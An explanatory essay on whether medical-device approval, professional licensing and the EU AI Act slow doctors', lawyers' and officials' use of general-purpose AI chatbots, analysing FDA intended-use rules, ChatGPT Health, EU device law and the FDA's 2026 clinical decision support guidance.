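# Do Sectoral Approval Regimes Slow the Use of General-Purpose AI in Medicine, Law and Government?

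## The claim that approval rules keep AI slow where errors are costly

A doctor has a patient with a fever, a rash and swollen joints, but no firm diagnosis. The doctor types the symptoms into a chatbot and asks what else could explain them. The chatbot runs on a general-purpose model, an AI model sold for any task with no stated medical purpose, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. No regulator has reviewed this model for diagnosing patients. The doctor reads the answer and orders one more blood test.

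Some writers on AI governance expect approval regimes to keep AI's spread slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Under an approval regime, nobody may sell a product or practise a profession until an authority has agreed. Medicine is among the most heavily regulated kinds of work. In most countries, companies need permission to sell many sorts of medical device, and doctors need permission to practise. Lawyers need a licence too. The doctor who asked a chatbot a question is an awkward case for that expectation, because asking took a minute and required no approval.

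### What a regime can control

A regime can control a product, a person or an act, and it matters a good deal which.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell many kinds of medical device, and software can count as a device. Whether it does depends largely on its intended use, meaning the purpose the maker gives it through claims, labels and design. Software sold for spotting strokes on brain scans is a device, but a general-purpose model whose seller never mentions strokes may well not be. Device approval binds the seller and mostly does not restrict a doctor who uses a model through a website. How the FDA should treat generative AI inside devices is still unsettled. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, providers and device companies sent the agency hundreds of comments on the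 question.

A professional licence regulates the person. A medical board, or the equivalent authority for lawyers, checks someone's education and exam results before letting them practise, and practising without a licence is illegal. Licence holders are largely free to choose where they get their ideas, and they have long used textbooks, colleagues and search engines.

Other rules apply to the act itself, either limiting who may perform it or making someone responsible for it. Only certain professionals may issue a prescription. A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for its contents. Some decisions about citizens are valid only if an official with the legal authority makes them. Such a rule can stop an AI system from issuing a prescription and still let it supply all of the reasoning behind it.

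Legislators could combine these controls differently. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill that the Cicero Institute, a policy group, wrote for US state legislatures. Under the bill, a state would license the company behind a clinical AI system as a health care provider, and the most independent systems could diagnose and prescribe without a human supervising each case. If the state took longer than 90 days to decide, the company would automatically get a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026. The bill's backers evidently believe that existing rules block something valuable, but the bill would allow AI to treat patients on its own, which is very different from a doctor asking AI for ideas.

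### The evidence from predictive tools

The best-known statement of the slow-AI view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be large but to take decades. They distinguish four stages, each with its own speed limits: the invention of a method, the building of products, adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use the technology) and diffusion (the wider social process through which use rises).

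"AI as Normal Technology" argues that there are already "extremely strong safety-related speed limits in highly consequential tasks", and that these are "often enforced through regulation". Its examples are the FDA's supervision of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act, which puts strict requirements on systems that it classes as high-risk. The paper predicts that AI will usually continue to spread slowly in such tasks.

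Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from an earlier paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*, for which they helped compile a list of about 50 applications in which machine learning predicts what a person will do or what will happen to them, and someone uses the prediction to make a decision. Typical applications predict criminal risk, insurance risk or child maltreatment. Most used decades-old statistical methods, usually a regression on a few hand-picked factors. More complex methods were rare, and none of the applications used transformers, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of this to safety, arguing that the more complex a model is, the harder it is to foresee in testing how it will fail in use.

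Their cautionary example is a tool from Epic, a maker of hospital software, for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its accuracy looked high in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing its predictions relied partly on physicians having already suspected sepsis.

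These examples are decent evidence that old methods persist in consequential work, but weaker evidence that approval rules are the reason. Epic's tool was already running in hospitals when it failed, so the case supports independent testing but is a poor example of a regulator keeping a tool out. Criminal courts and child-protection agencies have no counterpart to the FDA, yet they use the same kinds of old regression models. The AI Act came into force only in August 2024, too late to explain a lag of decades. Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly careful about this, calling the evidence "consistent with" their view and asking for more empirical work on the lag and its causes.

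The tools on the list are all predictive systems that an institution chooses, pays for and installs, not chatbots that a doctor can open on a phone.

### Doctors who open a chatbot on their own

Scott Alexander, a physician and writer, criticized that gap in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a mid-2025 reply written for the AI Futures Project. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. Alexander argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most conservative actors, whereas "the speed of adoption will be determined by the most aggressive".

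Adopting a sepsis tool in the 2010s involved the whole hospital. The medical director met with everyone concerned, made an official decision and paid the vendor millions. Technicians connected the tool to the hospital's systems, and doctors attended training sessions. Alexander notes that even the boldest hospital is probably pretty careful. A single curious doctor can start using a chatbot without this process. Alexander describes typing in a treatment plan and asking the model to identify any red flags or omissions, and reports that growing numbers of colleagues do the same. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In his view, this is a much deeper use of AI than reading off a sepsis probability, and it has "mostly bypassed institutions".

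He extends the argument to law and government. In law, he says, the public learns of the habit mainly when a lawyer cites a case that does not exist. For government, he points to press reports that a chatbot may have suggested the method behind the US tariffs of April 2025.

Alexander argues that the tools on the list of 50 have stopped mattering much because the technology "has simply passed them by". He does not deny that the FDA slows the sale of medical devices, and he allows that language models may not be deciding prison terms yet and that industrial uses face more barriers. His larger forecast also rests on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, so it could still hold if many hospitals were slow to adopt AI.

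Some of his evidence is thin. The tariff story is unproven, and the government denies it. He checks the 76% figure against the impression of one doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area, who is probably not typical. But the mechanism does not depend on the exact figure. If doctors can reach a model without involving their hospital, the caution of hospitals is a poor guide to how fast doctors will start using it.

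Narayanan and Kapoor gave a partial reply in September 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They did not offer a point-by-point rebuttal, because they felt that Alexander had mostly talked past them, but they did object specifically that "deployment is not diffusion". Deployment puts a model within reach of hundreds of millions of people, while diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. They note that almost a year after "thinking" models arrived in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users turned to one on any given day.

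The same test applies to doctors. A survey by the American Medical Association, the largest professional body for US doctors, found that a majority were using AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Those numbers are now old, and models have improved enormously since, but a headline figure for AI use can still include tasks such as transcription.

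Narayanan and Kapoor also say that malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation stop doctors from handing decisions over to ChatGPT. Of these, only device regulation involves approving a product. Professional codes govern how doctors behave, and doctors usually face liability for their actions after something has gone wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor approve of the habit Alexander describes, in which doctors ask a chatbot for a second opinion. They call it well-founded because even an unreliable model is very helpful for catching errors. Alexander sees the habit as a sign that AI has already arrived in high-stakes medicine, while Narayanan and Kapoor see a professional running a sensible check on a decision that remains the professional's own. Their disagreement depends on whether advice counts as a consequential use. If it does, Alexander's figures make the April 2025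 prediction look doubtful. If only delegated decisions count, the prediction seems much safer, but also much less surprising.

New capabilities now reach users at once, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept in the guide that losing the old delay "probably made diffusion slightly faster". Approval before sale delays that same step. A regulator can keep a new sepsis tool off the market for a year, but the general-purpose model is already on the market. By their account of the stages, then, most of what slows a doctor's use of a chatbot has to come later, from habit, employers, workflow or fear of a lawsuit.

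Their later writing is compatible with that reading. In November 2025 the magazine Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people who wrote the rival scenario (Alexander was not one of them). All five expect diffusion to stay fairly gradual until AI can do virtually everything that top humans can, and they agree that AI may still be unusable in "high-assurance settings" in 2029. The obstacles they describe are unreliability and the work of building infrastructure and new workflows. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, named regulation as one speed limit alongside the need to build products and reorganise work. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) names "the speed of human and organizational change" as the main bottleneck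 and treats the pace of diffusion as something that still needs evidence.

In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) made the strongest statement on regulation, saying that it "often straight up prohibits" productive uses of today's systems, in many cases for good reasons. Yet Narayanan described regulation as one of several barriers, along with reliability, integration with existing systems and the unwritten knowledge of each profession.

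### Four meanings of "slow"

Much of this argument is hard to settle because "slow" keeps changing its meaning. It can mean any of these:

- Fewer people use AI. The thing to count is the share of doctors, lawyers or officials who use it for their work at all. Alexander's 76% is a number of this kind.
- They start later. Here one counts the years between the day a method could have done the job and the day people began to rely on it. The 50 predictive tools are evidence of delay in this sense.
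- They use it less intensively. A doctor who asks one question a month and a doctor who asks about every patient are both users. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, which came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.
- They use it only for advice and not for action. The model suggests a drug, and a human decides whether to prescribe it.

Brookings' *AI growth acceleration versus distributional fairness* separates the extensive margin, which is how many firms and workers adopt AI, from the intensive margin, which is how deeply AI changes the way they work. Alexander objects to measuring the intensive margin in hours. He notes that people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that a chatbot could have produced a tariff schedule in a single session. His objection also holds in medicine, where one well-timed question can change a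 treatment, an effect that counting users misses too.

Approval need not cause all four kinds of slowness. If a regulator holds up a purpose-built product, meaning software that its maker designed or marketed for a particular professional task, doctors will start using that product later. But the number of doctors who use AI may not fall at all, because some will turn to a general-purpose model in the meantime. Where this shift, called displacement, is large, approval affects which AI doctors use more than whether they use any.

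Heavy use of AI does not guarantee that clients or patients gain much. In a report presented in a Lawfare discussion (Rozenshtein, Curl and colleagues, 2026), Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that structural features of the legal profession will keep AI from cutting legal costs dramatically any time soon. That could be true even if every lawyer used a chatbot constantly.

Rules about persons and acts constrain AI most at the point where advice becomes action, because they reserve the signature for a human. The technology has also had the most trouble at that point. Self-driving cars, which have to act, took over two decades to develop because safety limited how fast each round of real-world testing could grow. Narayanan argued in the July talk that, for the time being, an AI agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes settings, and being automated.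 The doctor's chatbot has the first two. His team had tested models released over roughly two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability, which includes giving the same result each time, rose by only five or ten percentage points. A hospital with no legal barrier might therefore still keep a human between the model and the patient. If doctors take a chatbot's advice but never let it act, that alone does not show whether the law or the error rate is the reason.

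## How intended use decides whether a model is regulated

Because device status depends so much on intended use, a company can greatly change its legal position by changing its claims about its software. This is true in Britain, the European Union and the United States, but within limits, particularly in the US, where the FDA may consider more than the label.

### The American test

Section 201(h) of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, as published on govinfo, defines a device as almost any article, from an implant to a "contrivance", intended to diagnose a disease or other condition, or to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. It also includes articles intended to affect the structure or function of the body. Accuracy is not part of the definition, so it covers a useless program sold for diagnosis but may not cover an excellent general-purpose model.

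*Meaning of intended uses*, section 801.4 of the FDA's regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations, governs how to establish a product's intended use. The test is the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. This is roughly what an outsider would infer from the evidence, regardless of what the company privately had in mind. The evidence can be the company's statements, the product's design or composition, or the circumstances in which the company distributes it.

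When the FDA proposed to amend this section in 2020, some commenters wanted only promotional claims to count as evidence of intended use. The agency refused, arguing in *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (Federal Register, 2021), the notice that accompanied the final rule, that firms could otherwise avoid regulation by keeping quiet about a product's purpose or lying about it. It cited decades of court decisions. In one case, a maker of latex surgeons' gloves denied intending them for medical procedures, but its only customer, the US government, bought them solely for medical use, and the court held that the gloves were devices. Another court was not persuaded by the label "not for drug use" on "incense" that its vendor meant as a substitute for cocaine. The Supreme Court left the issue open in a tobacco case in 2000, though four dissenting justices sided with the FDA.

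### When the maker knows but makes no medical claim

Companies that sell general-purpose models almost certainly know that doctors consult these models about patients. Under section 801.4, a maker's knowledge that people use its product for a purpose it neither labels nor advertises can be evidence that it intends that use. The 2021 amendment limits this rule, so that a firm does not acquire a new intended use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers use its device in that way.

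Some lawyers have read this limit as protection for chatbots. Zegarelli and Herling, in *The AI Search Engine Doctor Is Always In* (2023), concluded that the FDA could regulate a chatbot as a device only if the company promoted or encouraged its use for medical advice, and that knowing about such use was not enough. But the limit applies only to a device that the FDA has already approved, cleared or otherwise authorised, or has exempted from premarket notification. A general-purpose model on its own is none of these, so its maker gets less protection from this wording than the maker of an approved device. The limit also mentions only use by health care providers, so it would not cover patients who consult a chatbot themselves.

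Zegarelli and Herling's conclusion may still be roughly right in practice, for a different reason. In the cases the FDA cites, a seller's knowledge of how its product would be used was hardly ever the only evidence of intended use. The glove maker had one customer with one use for gloves. Another seller was offering nitrous oxide, which people inhale to get high, in balloons in the car park of a rock concert. These buyers had only one plausible reason to buy, whereas people pay for a general-purpose model to write emails and code, and some of them also ask it about a rash. The FDA also accepts that claims may matter more when a product has no physical effect on the body. Its example is honey, which one court treated as a drug because a seller had promoted it as a cure for various diseases. A model that only produces text is arguably closer to honey than to imitation cocaine, so the claims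 made for it may matter more.

None of this gives AI companies a safe threshold. The FDA decides case by case, and it warned in the 2021 notice that a single piece of evidence can sometimes be enough to establish intended use. Design is the most awkward kind of evidence for these companies. The agency's example is a stent whose size fits a different use from the one on its label. But the FDA does not count it as evidence of intended use when a firm sends doctors safety warnings about an unapproved use of a drug. If an AI company trained its model to recognise the signs of a heart attack and tell the user to call an ambulance, the company could call that a safety measure, and a critic could compare it to the stent. The existing examples do not seem to settle which is right.

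### ChatGPT Health

The argument now applies to real products, because makers have begun to market features specifically for health. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Users can upload their health records, and OpenAI says the product will help them understand test results, clarify medical concepts and prepare for appointments. OpenAI also says it supports medical care without replacing it and is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

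Quincy Martin and Alex Peile reject that position in *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, a 2026 article from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard. They argue that OpenAI's disclaimer does not settle intended use, since the FDA may draw on any relevant source, including how customers use the product. People will predictably ask about a lingering cough or a worrying mole to avoid a doctor's visit. If OpenAI has not built guardrails to prevent this, Martin and Peile consider that a deliberate design choice. A single diagnostic function brings a product under the FDA's authority, even if its other functions only encourage healthy living. They conclude that ChatGPT Health is a device and that the FDA should be obliged to act.

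Martin and Peile's argument about disclaimers is well founded, as the 2021 notice describes many sellers whose disclaimers failed. Their argument about guardrails is weaker, because the FDA's examples of design evidence involve something the maker built in, such as the stent's unusual size. Inferring intention from something left out is a bigger step. They might have made a stronger case with the features that OpenAI did build. A product that takes in and explains a person's laboratory results looks much more medical than a chatbot that merely fails to refuse a question.

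The FDA used similar reasoning against WHOOP, a company whose wrist strap gave daily blood pressure estimates. WHOOP maintained that the estimates were wellness information, but the FDA replied in a July 2025 warning letter that they were "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure (Honigman, *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies*). The FDA has since revised its wellness policy, mostly to the benefit of wearables, so WHOOP might fare better today, but the underlying exemption is still narrow. Congress exempted software for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle only if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease (Cooley, *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance*, 2026). That covers advice on sleep and exercise, but probably not an explanation of an abnormal liver test.

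Even if Martin and Peile are right about the definition, that doesn't mean anyone can make the FDA act. The agency often uses enforcement discretion, which means it states that it won't enforce a rule that still legally applies. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death tried to make the FDA act against the use of drugs for lethal injection that were not approved for that purpose. The Supreme Court held that courts should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule. The legal status of ChatGPT Health is open to dispute, but Martin and Peile say the FDA leaves it unregulated in practice.

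### Why the doctor needs no permission

Section 396 of title 21 of the United States Code, *Practice of medicine* (2024), limits the FDA's power over doctors. Nothing in the device law restricts a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer "any legally marketed device" to a patient for any condition within a legitimate professional relationship. The states are responsible for supervising doctors, and Health Law Advisor's *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers* traces this division of authority to the Tenth Amendment.

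Off-label use is the familiar example. A doctor may use an approved device, like an approved drug, for a condition that the FDA never considered, but the seller may not promote that use. Section 396 leaves that ban in place.

A doctor who consults a chatbot is in a similar position to one who uses a product off-label. But an off-label product has passed review for at least one purpose, and someone has checked how it is made, while a general-purpose model has not passed review for any purpose. As long as the model is not a device, the doctor does not need section 396, because asking it a question requires no more permission from the FDA than opening a textbook. If a court found that the model had been an unapproved device, it would not be "legally marketed", and the doctor could no longer rely on the section. Even then, the company that marketed the model would be the obvious target of any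 legal action.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it describes as neither guidance nor a change of policy. Katten reports in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* that the paper defines a generative AI device as a device under section 201(h) in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality. This definition assumes that the product is already a device, so it doesn't help a developer determine whether a chatbot is one. Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that this threshold question is critically important for many developers, and that the agency gave no view on which features fall on which side of the threshold. Covington expects formal policy to take months or years.

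The paper is clearer about foundation models, the general-purpose models that device makers build on. The FDA expects a device maker to evaluate its finished device rather than the underlying model. The model's developer could voluntarily file information with the agency, and device makers could then refer to it in their applications. Even a strict policy along these lines would leave a standalone model with no medical purpose unregulated as a medical device.

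### The British position

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), Britain's device regulator, gave unusually early guidance on when a language model counts as a medical device. Its *Large Language Models and software as a medical device*, published in March 2023, advised that a model is unlikely to be a device if its developers direct it only toward general purposes and make no medical claims. A model is likely to be a device if someone develops, adapts or directs it for specifically medical purposes, or if its developer claims that it can serve one. The MHRA also noted that a company building a medical product on another firm's model may be unable to get the records that device standards normally require, but it offered no exemption on that ground.

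British policy has moved since, but so far mainly through recommendations. In September 2025 the MHRA launched a commission of clinicians, regulators and AI leaders, which reported a year later in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). The MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026) summarises its central conclusion as that regulation should be more proportionate, follow a product through its whole life, and cover the health system as well as the product. On 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations in *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), which gives delivery priorities and first steps for each. Accepting a recommendation does not amend the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, so developers can presumably still expect a test based on purpose. The 2023 statement is a less reliable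 guide to products such as ChatGPT Health, which did not exist when the MHRA wrote it.

### Intended purpose in the European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction or treatment. The regulation defines "intended purpose" as the use that the manufacturer specifies on the label, in the instructions, in sales material and statements, and in the clinical evaluation. This list of evidence is shorter than the American one and doesn't include how customers actually use the product. A recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the law, adds that software for general purposes is not a medical device even when people use it in a healthcare setting.

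A manufacturer of software with a medical purpose must complete a conformity assessment, which is the procedure for showing that a product meets the regulation, and put a CE mark on the software before selling it. For most diagnostic software, an independent organisation called a notified body must take part in the assessment.

The AI Act adds a second set of rules for systems that it classes as high-risk, and a system can enter that class in two ways. The first is through product law, under which a medical device that relies on AI is high-risk if it needs an assessment by a notified body. The second is through a list of uses. The health entries include sorting emergency patients by urgency, deciding who is eligible for public healthcare, and pricing health insurance. The government entries include decisions on welfare benefits, several kinds of policing and border control, and helping judges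 to research and interpret facts and law. The list does not include a lawyer's research for a client or ordinary diagnosis, which can be high-risk only through device law.

Here too the intended purpose comes from the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name. But under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer, meaning a person or organisation that uses AI professionally, becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that the system becomes high-risk. The deployer then takes on the provider's obligations, including risk management, technical documentation and conformity assessment. If a welfare office tells its staff to have a chatbot assess every benefit claim, the office has arguably given the chatbot a purpose on the list, even if the chatbot's maker never mentioned benefits. An official who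 once asks the same chatbot to explain a regulation has probably not changed its purpose. The Act has no clear rule for the cases in between.

These obligations do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but the amendments of 2025–26 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The same delay applies to Article 25. Some hospitals and agencies may already be holding back because they expect the rules, but nobody can yet have broken the high-risk rules by asking a chatbot a question. The delay further weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's use of the AI Act as an example of an existing speed limit.

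### Does EU device law bind the physician?

Petersson, Irgang and colleagues take a much stricter view of the device rules in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (2026), their study of how Swedish physicians use unauthorised AI tools. They argue that such use lacks more than the employer's permission. In their account, software for diagnosis must undergo conformity assessment before clinical use, but ChatGPT has not done so and carries no CE mark. They conclude that a physician who uses it for clinical reasoning lacks a legal basis, and that the practice is "unauthorized at the regulatory level".

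This argument has a gap. The article that Petersson and colleagues cite defines a device by its manufacturer's intended purpose, and they observe that general-purpose tools are not classified as medical devices. If ChatGPT is not a device, the regulation doesn't require it to have a CE mark. Their conclusion holds only if the physician's purpose replaces the manufacturer's, which the definition doesn't provide for.

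The EU's Court of Justice faced a similar question in 2012. BioSemi sold a system that records electrical activity in the brain, and a competitor, Brain Products, complained that the system had no CE mark as a medical device. BioSemi said it did not intend the system for medical use. The court held that the law could not require a product to be certified as a medical device if its manufacturer had not conceived it for medical purposes. The court was applying an older directive, but the current regulation still refers to the manufacturer's intention.

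The best support for Petersson and colleagues would be a rule that someone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market takes on the manufacturer's obligations. That rule might cover a clinic that offers a CE-marked heart monitor for detecting epilepsy, but it is hard to apply to a doctor who types a question into a product that was never a device. Petersson and colleagues are more cautious elsewhere in the article, writing that some of these practices "may constitute regulatory violations".

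Their strong claim therefore looks wrong on the text of the law. Device law binds whoever places a product on the market or puts it into service, and a physician who merely consults a chatbot does neither. The physician may still be breaking other rules. A hospital can forbid the tool, data protection law can prohibit pasting in a patient's records, and the regulation leaves each country free to organise its own health care. "Unauthorised" may well be a fair word for the practice, but none of these rules involves approving the product, and a physician can satisfy some of them by leaving out anything that identifies the patient.

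### One question about chest pain, asked four ways

Suppose a doctor is seeing a 58-year-old man whose chest hurts when he climbs stairs. The doctor describes the case to a model and asks what could be causing the pain and what to rule out first. The wording and the underlying model stay the same throughout.

A chatbot sold for any task, with no medical claim from its maker, is probably not a medical device in the US, though some doubt remains about how much the maker's knowledge of medical use counts. In Britain the 2023 statement suggests the same, and in the EU the chatbot is general-purpose software. A doctor can therefore use it without a device regulator approving it first, but remains responsible for what happens to the patient.

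In a consumer health mode, the maker now advertises help with health and invites users to upload their records, but denies that it offers diagnosis. The maker's legal risk has risen in all three places because regulators can examine its claims and design features as well as its disclaimer. The US exemption for healthy-lifestyle software offers little protection when a user asks about chest pain. The doctor's position has hardly changed. If the patient asks the question instead, no professional checks the answer, and the US exemption for software that advises professionals is unavailable.

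If the maker sells doctors a clinician edition of the model for use in their clinical work, a medical purpose becomes much harder to deny. In the US, the maker's best hope of avoiding regulation is the exemption for advice to professionals, which depends partly on whether the doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* warns developers of products based on language models to consider whether doctors can get enough information about the training data to do so. EU device law has no equivalent exemption. An edition sold only for drafting letters could stay outside the law, but one sold to help with diagnosis is a device. EU rules put such software in at least the second-lowest risk class, IIa, and in the highest class if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, as a missed heart attack can. The maker would need a notified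 body to assess the product, which would also be high-risk under the AI Act once the postponed rules apply. A company might reasonably decide not to sell the edition in Europe, where doctors would still be using the general-purpose chatbot.

A hospital might build a wrapper by buying access to the model, writing instructions for assessing chest pain, connecting it to patient records and giving it to its staff. The hospital then determines the tool's intended purpose, whatever the model's developer has claimed. In the US, the exemption for advice to professionals may cover the tool. If it doesn't, the FDA's registration rules exempt licensed practitioners who make or alter devices solely for use in their own practice, but it is less certain that this exemption covers a large hospital that gives a tool to hundreds of staff. If the hospital sold the wrapper to others, it would be an ordinary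 manufacturer.

In the EU, a health institution may make devices for its own use without a CE mark, but it has to meet basic safety requirements, run a quality management system, and show that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. Because no notified body is involved, a hospital's wrapper around a chatbot might also avoid being classed as high-risk under the AI Act's rules for products. It would still be high-risk if the emergency department used it to decide which patients to see first, because the Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use. From December 2027, the hospital could then have a provider's obligations for a model it did not train. A doctor in the same department could still use the chatbot directly on a phone to ask about a patient.

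## The exemption for software that advises professionals

A company that sells doctors an AI model for work with patients can hardly deny that the product has a medical purpose, but it may not need the FDA's permission. The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016, removed five kinds of software from the legal definition of a device. These include healthy-lifestyle software and some clinical decision support, the industry's term for software that advises health professionals. The decision-support exemption is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

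Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria; otherwise it is a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. This guidance is not binding, but it shows companies what the agency is likely to enforce. The criteria apply to each function separately, so one product can contain both exempt and regulated functions. They matter mainly to companies that adapt a general-purpose model for clinicians, since a model with no medical purpose is probably not a device anyway.

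### No images or signals

The exemption covers software only if its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body. Medical images include scans, tissue slides and any picture that software analyses for a medical purpose, even if it was not taken for one. A pattern means repeated measurements, so the software may use a single blood glucose result from a laboratory but not a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two but draws the line fairly strictly. In one of its examples, software counts as a device because it examines just five consecutive intervals between heartbeats.

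A chatbot can qualify for the exemption if doctors give it only words and single results. It can work from a radiologist's written report, or from a note that an electrocardiogram (ECG) showed an irregular rhythm. If the maker invites doctors to upload the ECG trace itself, that function doesn't qualify, even if the advice is the same. The rule also excludes some text. A file listing a patient's genetic variants counts as a pattern, although a language model can read it as easily as a letter.

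### Medical information

The software must display, analyse or print information about a patient or general medical information, such as clinical studies and guidelines. Nearly everything a doctor would type about a case qualifies, including age, symptoms and most test results.

The model's own contribution is harder to classify. The FDA expects general medical information to be clinical studies, guidelines or material independently verified to a similar standard. General-purpose models learned from internet text, most of which nobody verified. It is therefore much easier to argue that a tool qualifies for the exemption if it searches medical journals and answers from what it finds than if it answers from its training. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a set of training slides by FDA officials, gives an example of software that fails this criterion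 because it bases a specific diagnosis on information that nobody can trace to accepted sources.

### Recommendations to a professional

The software must support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. "Professional" covers anyone with a licence, registration or certificate to provide health care, including nurses, pharmacists and dentists.

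The FDA interprets a recommendation as something that leaves the professional with a decision to make. Lists of possible diagnoses and ranked lists of treatments count as recommendations. The FDA excludes any "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" and anything the maker intends to replace the professional's judgment.

A chatbot can fall inside or outside the exemption depending on how the doctor words the question. If the doctor asks what could explain a fever, a rash and swollen joints, the chatbot will probably give a list. If the doctor asks what the patient has, it may name one disease. Older decision-support software produced output in a format its maker had fixed in advance, so the maker could design it to qualify for the exemption, but a chatbot's maker doesn't know what the doctor will ask.

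### A basis that the professional can check

The software must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, and its maker must not intend the professional to rely primarily on them. The FDA suggests that makers identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and explain in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. The output should also show relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing data. Makers may use another approach if it achieves the same thing.

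This is the hardest criterion for a chatbot to meet, as two of the FDA's examples show. Software that ranks cancer drugs by searching a database of clinical studies meets it because the doctor can see how the maker selected the studies and can read the full reports and a short summary of each study's strength. An algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites to suggest how to follow up a mammogram fails because the doctor can't tell what it took from the patient's record, whether its developers tested it on independent data, or which variables influenced the result.

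A language model answering from memory looks a lot like the mammogram algorithm. Citations bring it closer to the cancer tool, but a model can cite a study that had little to do with how it reached its answer. That may not matter much, since a doctor who reads the study can judge the advice regardless of what produced it. But the FDA also wants the doctor to understand how the software applied its logic to the particular patient, which a reference list doesn't show.

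The criterion concerns what the maker intends the software to make possible, so a product does not become a device just because a doctor never opens its citations.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA issued drafts of its guidance in 2017 and 2019 and a final version in September 2022, which was unpopular with industry. *Legal expert* (Al-Faruque, 2022) reported one lawyer's view that the final version was a "disaster" and contradicted the Cures Act. The National Law Review lists the former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb among those who raised concerns. The FDA replaced the 2022 version on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment, and reissued the new version on 29 January with a minor correction.

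The most important change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, by the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), compares the texts and finds that the 2022 version classed software as a device if it gave "a single, specific, selected output or solution" rather than a list of options. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that developers apparently had to offer alternatives even when only one option made clinical sense. The FDA still holds that such software fails the criterion on recommendations, but it now exercises enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria. Its examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic and software that names a single diagnosis when the alternatives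 are highly improbable.

Covington notes that the FDA doesn't explain how a developer should decide when only one option is appropriate. This gap is serious for language models because the maker of a chatbot would need to make that decision correctly for any question in medicine, whereas the maker of an antibiotic tool can work through the likely cases with specialists before selling it.

The FDA treated risk scores similarly. In 2022 it stated that a risk score for a specific disease was a specific output, so software that produced one was a device. It has since deleted that statement. It now exercises discretion over software that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, and over software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. If the first tool predicted a heart problem within the next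 24 hours, it would still be a device. Gonzalez and Newberger observe that the FDA does not say which time frames in between would be acceptable.

The FDA still excludes software for time-critical decisions from the exemption, but its reason has changed. In 2022 it said that such software failed the criterion on recommendations. It now says that the software fails the criterion on independent review, because the professional has no time to check the reasoning. Software must meet all four criteria to be exempt, so failing either one rules it out.

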